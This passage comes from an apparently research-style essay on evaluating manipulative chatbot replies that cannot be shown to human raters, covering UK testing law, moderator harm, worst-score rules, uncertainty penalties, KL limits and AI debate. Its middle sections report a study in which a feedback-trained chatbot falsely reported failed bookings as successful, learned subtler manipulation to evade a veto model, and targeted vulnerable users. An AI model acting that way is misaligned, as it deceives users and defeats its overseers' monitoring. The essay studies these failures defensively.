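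The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The government also plans to have a group of experts oversee the work. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), the group will guard against leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing. The power permits testing but doesn't require it. In Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomes the plan but argues that testing should be mandatory.

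The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that it extends to some text too, such as advice on grooming techniques.

But the Act defines testing as work done to find out whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone has built or adapted it to do so. The defence probably wouldn't cover measuring how well a detector recognises existing images or how well a simulator predicts people's verdicts on them, so researchers would still have to work through the police or another body that may lawfully hold the images. Researchers don't need a defence to show an adult the company's reply about family photos, because doing so isn't a crime.

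The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The provisions that came into force in June 2026 did not include this offence. The offence has defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom, but none for researchers in general, who would need a minister's authorisation.

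Demand for validated detectors will probably grow. In November 2026 Ofcom finalised rules that require large platforms to detect abuse material even if nobody has catalogued it, though only in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

Catalogued images are much easier to handle because somebody has already judged them, and every later search reuses that judgment. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes how border officers scan phones for images already in a police database. If the software finds a match, it alerts the officer without displaying the image. Nobody has judged a new image, so a developer needs someone to look at it to check whether the detector is right.

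### People who see harmful material for a living

Another viewing can still harm police examiners and content moderators who have already seen a great deal of harmful material. Coelho and colleagues chose a method that needs few labels partly to avoid giving more work to police units where mental health problems are already serious.

In the survey of 188 moderators, nearly all had at least moderate distress. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by US moderators over post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. As part of a lawsuit in Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed the disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content. These lawsuits show that the harm can be serious, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. A settlement isn't a court's finding, and moderators who are ill have more reason to sue than those who are well.

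In 2019, Google tested greyscale and blurring as ways to protect working reviewers. Greyscale eased the emotional impact of the work, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to judge. Interactive blurring worked better in a separate experiment with crowd workers, who could uncover parts of an image when they needed to. It reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate.

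These protections do little for someone reading a manipulative message, because the text is just as persuasive in greyscale. The nearest equivalent to blurring is a summary that leaves out the persuasive wording, but then the reader rates the summary instead of the message.

Limits on working hours may do more. The survey linked frequent exposure to greater distress, which suggests that shorter shifts would help, but doesn't prove it, since the moderators who saw more may have differed in other ways. A limit also spreads the work over more people. If the company needs 300 viewings, ten readers could do 30 each or 100 readers could do three each. The second plan is better if harm builds up with repetition, but it puts ten times as many people at risk if a single message can leave a reader with a false belief.

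Experience may also change how moderators rate. Someone who has read many appeals to fear may spot the next one immediately, or may be so used to them that it seems mild. Either way, a simulator that matches moderators could be wrong about ordinary users. For considered judgments, experience is an advantage as long as it hasn't desensitised the moderator.

The company can measure how moderators differ from ordinary raters by having both groups judge the same permitted replies. Suppose moderators' approval is 2 percentage points lower in tier 0, 8 points lower in tier 1 and 20 points lower in tier 2. The company could correct for these gaps within the permitted tiers, but for withheld replies it would have to extrapolate again, this time about raters instead of replies. It should also compare new moderators with experienced ones. If approval falls steadily with months on the job, habituation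 is a more likely explanation than the kind of person who takes the job, although moderators quitting early could produce the same pattern.

### Learning from exposure that has already happened

Some people have already had experiences that an ethics board would never let researchers impose on them. A person harmed in a long conversation with a chatbot can donate the log. Banks and police hold records of frauds, often including the messages that persuaded the victim to pay, and archives hold a century of propaganda. These records involve real stakes, unlike experiments with invented investment funds and small bonuses, and using them doesn't require manipulating anyone new.

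A simulator might be built to predict either a person's reaction at the time or their considered judgment. A log of what they wrote and did records the reaction. An interview afterwards, once they understand what happened, gives something closer to their considered judgment. The interview can't replace the log, because someone who has lost their savings will find it hard to say how convincing the first message seemed.

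The difficulty is that people choose whether to come forward. Suppose 10,000 people receive similar manipulative messages and 500 of them are taken in. Later, 100 of the 500 donate their logs. The other 9,500 people ignored the message and have nothing to report. The company tests two simulators on the donated logs. One predicts that every message succeeds. The other considers the message and the recipient, and is right about 400 of the 500 people who were taken in and 9,000 of the 9,500 who weren't. If the donors are typical of those taken in, the results are:

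| Simulator | Right about the 100 donors | Right about all 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts success every time | 100% | 5% |
| Considers message and recipient | 80% | 94% |

On the donated logs, the useless simulator looks perfect and ranks above the good one. Collecting another thousand logs in the same way wouldn't help, because they too would come only from people who were fooled.

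A few records of failure would change this. Suppose 19 of the 9,500 unaffected people also sent in their logs. The company would then have a fifth of the successes and 0.2% of the failures, so it should count each success as 5 people and each failure as 500. The simulator that always predicts success would be right about 100 × 5 = 500 people and wrong about 19 × 500 = 9,500, which gives its correct accuracy of 5%. Random checks by humans use the same weighting, but there the company sets the probabilities itself. Here it would have to estimate how likely each kind of person is to send in logs. Even if it knew those probabilities, 19 failures would give only a rough estimate of accuracy.

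Victims who come forward may not be typical, either. Someone who lost £20,000 has more reason to report a fraud than someone who lost £20, and shame keeps some victims silent. People who still believe what they were told don't know they have anything to report. Records of victims therefore tend to leave out the most successful manipulation, which nobody discovers.

Donated logs are still useful for catching a simulator that underestimates danger. If it predicts that a message would fool nobody, and the message fooled 100 people, the prediction is wrong no matter how those people got into the sample. But a safety team can't learn from such cases how often the simulator raises a false alarm.

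The logs of long conversations also include some failed attempts to encourage a delusion. A user who eventually accepted a delusion may have rejected the chatbot's first 20 attempts, so the company can test whether the simulator predicts which attempts fail. This exposes a simulator that always predicts success, but only for people who eventually gave way, because these logs don't include people who would have closed the window after the second attempt.

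### Starting from everyone who was exposed

A better sample includes everyone who received a message, whatever they did next. The company may already have such a sample on its servers. Suppose it finds that an earlier version of its chatbot sent the family-photos reply to 4,000 users who asked how to cancel, and that 60% of them kept their subscriptions. Among 4,000 users who received plain instructions, 45% kept theirs. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the reply raised the share who stayed by 15 percentage points, and the company can check whether its simulator predicts that increase.

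The groups may have differed from the start, because the chatbot might have sent the manipulative reply mainly to users who already sounded undecided, many of whom would have stayed anyway. The comparison is much stronger if the company assigned the two versions at random, as firms often do when they test a new product. Software can count the cancellations without any employee reading the conversations, but the users never agreed to this use of their data, so the company still needs a lawful basis and an ethical review. It also owes an explanation to the 4,000 people it misled. The records are limited to what users did and don't include their ratings or beliefs.

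Occasionally an accident exposes some people and not others in a way that resembles random assignment. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott studied the Rwandan radio station RTLM, which encouraged the genocide of 1994. Hills blocked its signal in some villages and not in others nearby, for reasons that had little to do with the people living there. By comparing these villages, he estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of the participation in the violence. No experiment could ethically measure an effect like that. The villages without reception provide a comparison group, which a collection of victims' stories lacks.

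Such an estimate is hard to use for validating a simulator of responses to individual messages, because it covers months of broadcasts and whole villages. If the simulator is built on a language model, its training data may also include reports of the outcome, so obscure material is a better test if someone recorded who was exposed to it and what they did afterwards.

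## Whether accuracy on withheld inputs is needed at all

Getting even a few human judgments of withheld replies takes a lot of trouble, so the company may wonder whether it could do without them. A reply too manipulative to show to a paid rater is surely too manipulative to send to a customer. The company could therefore treat every such reply as bad:

1. If the company may not show a reply to an adult who has agreed to read it, it may not send that reply to users, who haven't agreed.
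2. Training should therefore give every withheld reply the worst possible score.
3. If the company fixes a reply's score in advance, nobody needs to predict how people would rate it.

On this view, the simulator's accuracy on withheld replies doesn't matter, because every withheld reply would get the worst score. This worst-score rule would help a lot in training. When the simulator overrated 100 of the 2,000 withheld replies, keeping the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies to each prompt picked an overrated one 63% of the time. The rule would reduce that to zero if the company could recognise every withheld reply.

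Premise 1 is convincing for manipulation, but less so for material that the company withholds because it distresses raters. A rater might have to read hundreds of accounts of torture in a week, whereas a historian who asks a chatbot for one account wants to read it. Under the worst-score rule, the chatbot would learn to refuse the historian. The company should therefore apply the rule only to replies that would be bad for users too.

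### The classifier at the boundary

Premise 2 requires the company to recognise withheld replies. The chatbot may write millions of new replies during training, so the company needs software, a boundary classifier, to sort them. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of withheld replies and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. Of the company's 100,000 replies, it catches 1,900 withheld ones, misses 100 and flags 980 permitted ones. If the simulator overrates the 100 missed replies, the company is back to a 63% chance of picking one of them.

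False alarms matter too. Some users really will lose their photos if they cancel, and an honest warning about this looks much like a reply that exploits the fear of losing photos. If the classifier flags such warnings, the chatbot will learn to leave them out.

Manipulation is also hard to recognise in borderline cases. Akbulut and colleagues tested the model judge that counted manipulative tactics in their study. It was 94.8% accurate on clear examples labelled by outside experts. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it was 57.3% accurate against two human labellers. Experts agreed little with the model judge (0.15) or with laypeople (−0.05) on these harder cases, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be cases with no settled answer.

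Manipulative text can also look ordinary. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, had language models rewrite persuasive texts and then tested whether four models could detect the persuasion. More intense persuasion was easier to detect, while subtler persuasion lowered the detectors' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 20.42%. They didn't test whether the subtler texts still persuaded people, and most persuasion isn't manipulation. Still, a chatbot under pressure to avoid a classifier could also become subtler.

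*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports an experiment in which this happened. Researchers trained a small chatbot on feedback from simulated users, including some who wanted to book tickets. When the booking system failed, the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations. The chatbot stopped falsely reporting bookings but began steering users away from booking at all, which seems harder to detect. Vetoes often reduced harm in other settings. The researchers also tried training the chatbot against vetoed replies, which is close to the worst-score rule, but no version was clearly best.

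In the same study, when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to target those users and behaved normally with almost everyone else. A boundary classifier that is given the reply but no information about the user could easily miss this targeting.

### Why the company has to audit what passes

The company can't, in general, discover the classifier's mistakes by watching training closely, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study training with a fixed checker that accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones. The training record contains only the checker's verdicts and whatever follows from them, so it would look the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong.

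Developers also cannot learn from the training record how to reduce the errors safely. Suppose the classifier passes replies A and B, and the record would be the same whether A is manipulative and B honest or the reverse. A change that makes A rarer would reduce manipulation in the first case but honest advice in the second.

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to audit some accepted responses for correctness and use the results to adjust training. In their experiment with a language model, the checker's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the fall.

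Audits would expose few people to manipulative replies. In the example, 97,120 replies pass the classifier, including 100 manipulative ones, so trained readers who check a random 1,000 would find about one on average. If they found none, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the replies that passed were manipulative. But that limit is too weak for strong optimisation. If 0.3% of replies were manipulative and the simulator overrated them all enough to rank them above the rest, its top choice from 1,000 replies would be manipulative 95% of the time.

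### When a worst score is no answer

Premise 3 is true for training a chatbot, but the company may also need a simulator to assess messages it didn't write and can't prevent. Suppose it runs an email service and its software flags 2,000 incoming messages as manipulative, but its staff can investigate only 200. The staff should investigate a message that would deceive one recipient in 20 before one that would deceive one in 10,000, and giving both the worst score doesn't help them choose.

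A safety team also needs to know how large the effect is. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Whether a chatbot falls under that prohibition depends partly on how people would respond to it.

The worst-score rule can even make danger harder to measure. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, compared automated tests of how persuasive language models are, including at forms of persuasion that would be unethical to test on people. Some models refused some tasks, mostly those involving manipulation, which lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Dementaviciute and colleagues suggest that a persuasion score reflects both how persuasive a model can be and how readily it tries. A chatbot trained under the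 worst-score rule may score low because it does not try to persuade, and someone who removed that training might find its ability intact.

So the rule is a sensible default for training, but it makes the company depend on the boundary classifier and doesn't answer the safety team's question. Researchers have developed less drastic versions of the idea.

### Abstaining

A simulator can decline to predict. Suppose it earns 1 point for a correct prediction, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. If its chance of being right is p, a prediction earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it should predict only when

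p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the threshold is 90%. The company's simulator is right 97% of the time in tier 0, 92% in tier 1 and 85% in tier 2, so it should abstain on tier 2. It then makes 3,700 errors in 90,000 predictions, or 4.1% instead of 5%, but gives no answer for the 8,000 permitted replies in tier 2. Nobody knows p for withheld replies, so the company can't apply the formula to them. It has to make the simulator abstain on them using a shift detector or the boundary classifier.

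A high penalty can make a model useless. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems with this scoring. With λ = 3, answering scores better on average than abstaining if the model is right more than 75% of the time. After training, the model responded "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts. With a penalty less than a third as large, it abstained on 11% of the problems that had been difficult for it and 1% of the others.

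The company also has to decide what reward the chatbot gets when the simulator abstains. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which lets a model stop partway through an answer, gives every abstention the same fixed reward, and developers adjust it to control how often the model abstains. In a reward model, setting it too high would be dangerous. Suppose the company gives a neutral 0.5 whenever the simulator abstains, and the best honest answer to some question gets only 0.4. The chatbot would then get a higher reward by writing something the simulator can't judge. The reward for abstention therefore has to be lower than the reward for any honest answer the company wants, which is close to the worst-score rule.

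### Scoring by a lower bound

Instead of abstaining, the simulator can lower the scores of replies it is unsure about:

lower bound = r − m × u

Here r is the usual score, u is the estimated uncertainty, and m sets how cautious the company wants to be. Suppose plain instructions for cancelling score 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the withheld reply about family photos scores 3 with an uncertainty of 1. If m is 2, their lower bounds are 1.3 and 1.0, so the plain instructions rank higher. But if the photo reply looks ordinary and its uncertainty is only 0.2, its lower bound is 2.6 and it ranks higher instead.

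Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a more general formula from the whole range of scores that a reply might deserve:

cautious score = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

A smaller β means more caution. Suppose a reply is equally likely to deserve an 8 or a 2. With β = 10, its score is about 4.6, close to the average of 5. With β = 1, its score is about 2.7, and as β approaches zero, the score approaches 2, the worst case. If a withheld reply might deserve anything from 1 to 10, the worst case is 1. The worst-score rule is therefore the most cautious kind of lower-bound scoring, applied when nothing is known about the reply. Miao and colleagues prove that InfoRM's distance penalty is equivalent to cautious scoring within InfoRM's internal representation.

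Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a simple version. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and used its prediction error as u. A language model with 3 billion parameters then wrote 512 answers to each problem, and the researchers measured how often the selected answer was correct:

| Test | Score alone | Uncertainty penalty alone | Both |
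|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On school mathematics, the penalty did not reduce usefulness. The result with the penalty was better than 79.3%, the best that the score alone achieved with any number of answers. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

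On the other two tests, the researchers would have done better to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical answer. They had trained the small network only on school mathematics, so all the methods were being applied to unfamiliar material. The results are encouraging for a company worried about strange replies, but much less so for one worried about manipulation in friendly, ordinary prose, because the penalty favors replies that look familiar.

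### Staying close to rated replies

The company could also limit how far training moves the chatbot away from the replies people rated. The usual way is the KL penalty, under which training maximises

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting chatbot

The best policy under this penalty follows the exponential formula given earlier for overoptimisation, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes as a ratio. For outputs A and B with scores r_A and r_B,

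new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose withheld replies start at 2% of the chatbot's output and the simulator scores them 2 points above permitted ones. With β = 1, their odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and their share reaches 13%. With β = 4, their share reaches only 3.3%. But the penalty limits improvements as much as mistakes. A new and better way of explaining cancellations that also starts at 2% and scores 2 points higher would end at the same 13% or 3.3%.

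A limit on movement does offer one real guarantee, and nobody has to read a withheld reply to get it. If s is the new share of withheld replies, the chatbot's total KL divergence is at least

s × ln(s / 0.02) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s) / 0.98)

The company can measure the divergence and stop training when it reaches a chosen limit. The formula then gives the highest possible share of withheld replies. If the simulator's error rate on permitted replies stays at 5%, the worst-case bounds give the highest possible total error:

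| Limit on KL divergence | Highest share withheld | Highest total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 2% | 6.9% |
| 0.01 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 15% |
| 1 | 43% | 46% |
| 3.9 or more | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee is useful only for very light training. Keeping the best of 148 replies already gives a KL divergence of about 4, and at that divergence the chatbot could in principle write only withheld replies.

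Strict limits block much of the possible improvement when the best behaviour is far from the starting point. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared penalties of different strengths under two measures of distance. Often no strength worked, because a penalty strong enough to stop the exploitation of a faulty reward also prevented the intended improvements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the method depends on a starting model that is already good.

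Some developers loosen the limit by resetting it, so that the penalty applies to distance from a recent version of the chatbot. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), k rounds with resets should in theory match a single round with the penalty divided by k. In experiments, the resets gave a significantly higher true reward than a single round. The company would still lose its guarantee, because ten rounds could take the chatbot far from anything people had rated, even if each round moved it only a short distance.

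Lower-bound scoring can replace the limit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a reward model trained to score pessimistically needed no KL penalty, whereas results with an ordinary reward model got much worse without the penalty. The company would then rely entirely on the reward model to give suitably low scores to replies that nobody had rated.

### Debates that tolerate wrong answers

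All these methods avoid relying on human judgment where it is missing. Another approach relies on it but allows for some mistakes. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue about a claim, breaking it into smaller and smaller questions until a person can answer one directly. To find out whether the reply about family photos is misleading, for example, a person might only have to read the terms of service and say whether cancelling deletes photos, without ever seeing the reply.

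Irving, who helped invent the method, describes debate as a way to evaluate a huge computation without carrying out all of it. In the full computation, people would answer every small question, but in a debate, the debaters choose which ones are worth asking. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may give the wrong answer, in which case a perfect debate would also give the wrong answer.

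In 2025 Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed a way to absorb some of this bias. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. The fraction is relative to some distribution of questions, μ. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it under an extra rule:

1. Bob chooses a classifier that marks certain questions.
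2. If the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
3. The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size. Real debaters can't write out a verdict on every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it afresh whether to reject each question. Testing the copy on random questions from μ shows whether it rejects too many. Irving acknowledges that it could be very hard for the copy to anticipate as much as it would need to.

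Under this rule, Alice can lose even when she is right. Suppose μ consists of 100,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may mark 1,000. If Alice's argument rests on 20 of the questions, Bob can mark all 20 and win. Wei Dai raised an extreme version of this problem, a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could rewrite all the relevant ones.

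A more basic problem is deciding which questions μ should contain. It could describe the questions people normally face, or the ones that trained debaters end up asking. Suppose people are wrong about 1,000 of the 100,000 normal questions. A dishonest debater has an incentive to steer towards those 1,000, and if most debates end on one of them, people will be wrong most of the time even though ε is still 1% on normal questions. Similarly, a simulator could be wrong about every one of the company's withheld replies, and this would add only two percentage points to its error rate.

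Using the debaters' own questions avoids that mismatch. The company can record these questions, but it must still find out how often people answer them wrongly, and the questions may change with further training.

Dai asked how an experiment could establish ε when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Irving replied that if μ is known, researchers can put far more effort into a sample of questions, using teams of experts and plenty of time, and see how often ordinary answers differ from the results. His other suggestion, which he conceded isn't amazing, was to set ε by what is practical, raising it until the AI stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little.

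The first reply is reasonable where extra effort produces better answers, but extra effort doesn't always help. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues researched each question for about 20 minutes and were still wrong about a quarter of the time. If the high-effort answers share the ordinary answers' mistakes, the measured ε will be too low. The second reply gives a way to measure how much error the method can tolerate, but not how much error people make. If the AI stops being useful above an ε of 1% and people are wrong 5% of the time, the method isn't safe.

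Later work makes debates more efficient without settling this. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can object that Alice's argument depends too much on single pieces of evidence. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support it, and Bob has at least that chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrongly counted paper could change the verdict, so Bob objects and she loses.

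If Alice's argument has three such levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 4³ = 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, and about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Checking everything with 99 papers at each level would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better than debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a method that needs only one AI. If the conclusion would still hold with a fraction ε of the human answers wrong, a person has to check roughly 1/ε answers.

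Both papers take the person's final answers as the standard of correctness, so a bias that people share remains uncorrected. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people who carry out a check wrongly, but it needs a limit on how often this happens, which someone still has to measure for each application.

In another exchange, Dai doubted that anyone could say exactly where an imperfect theory holds, and Irving answered that it may be enough to know where people have tested it. Physicists knew the speeds and sizes at which they had tested Newton's laws even before they had a better theory, and AI debaters could likewise argue that a question lies outside the range where human answers are reliable. Irving accepted that this would limit the AI's uses. If a debate about a withheld reply ended with the conclusion that the question was outside that range, the company would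 have a reason to abstain or give the reply the worst score, but its safety team still wouldn't know how many people the reply would deceive.
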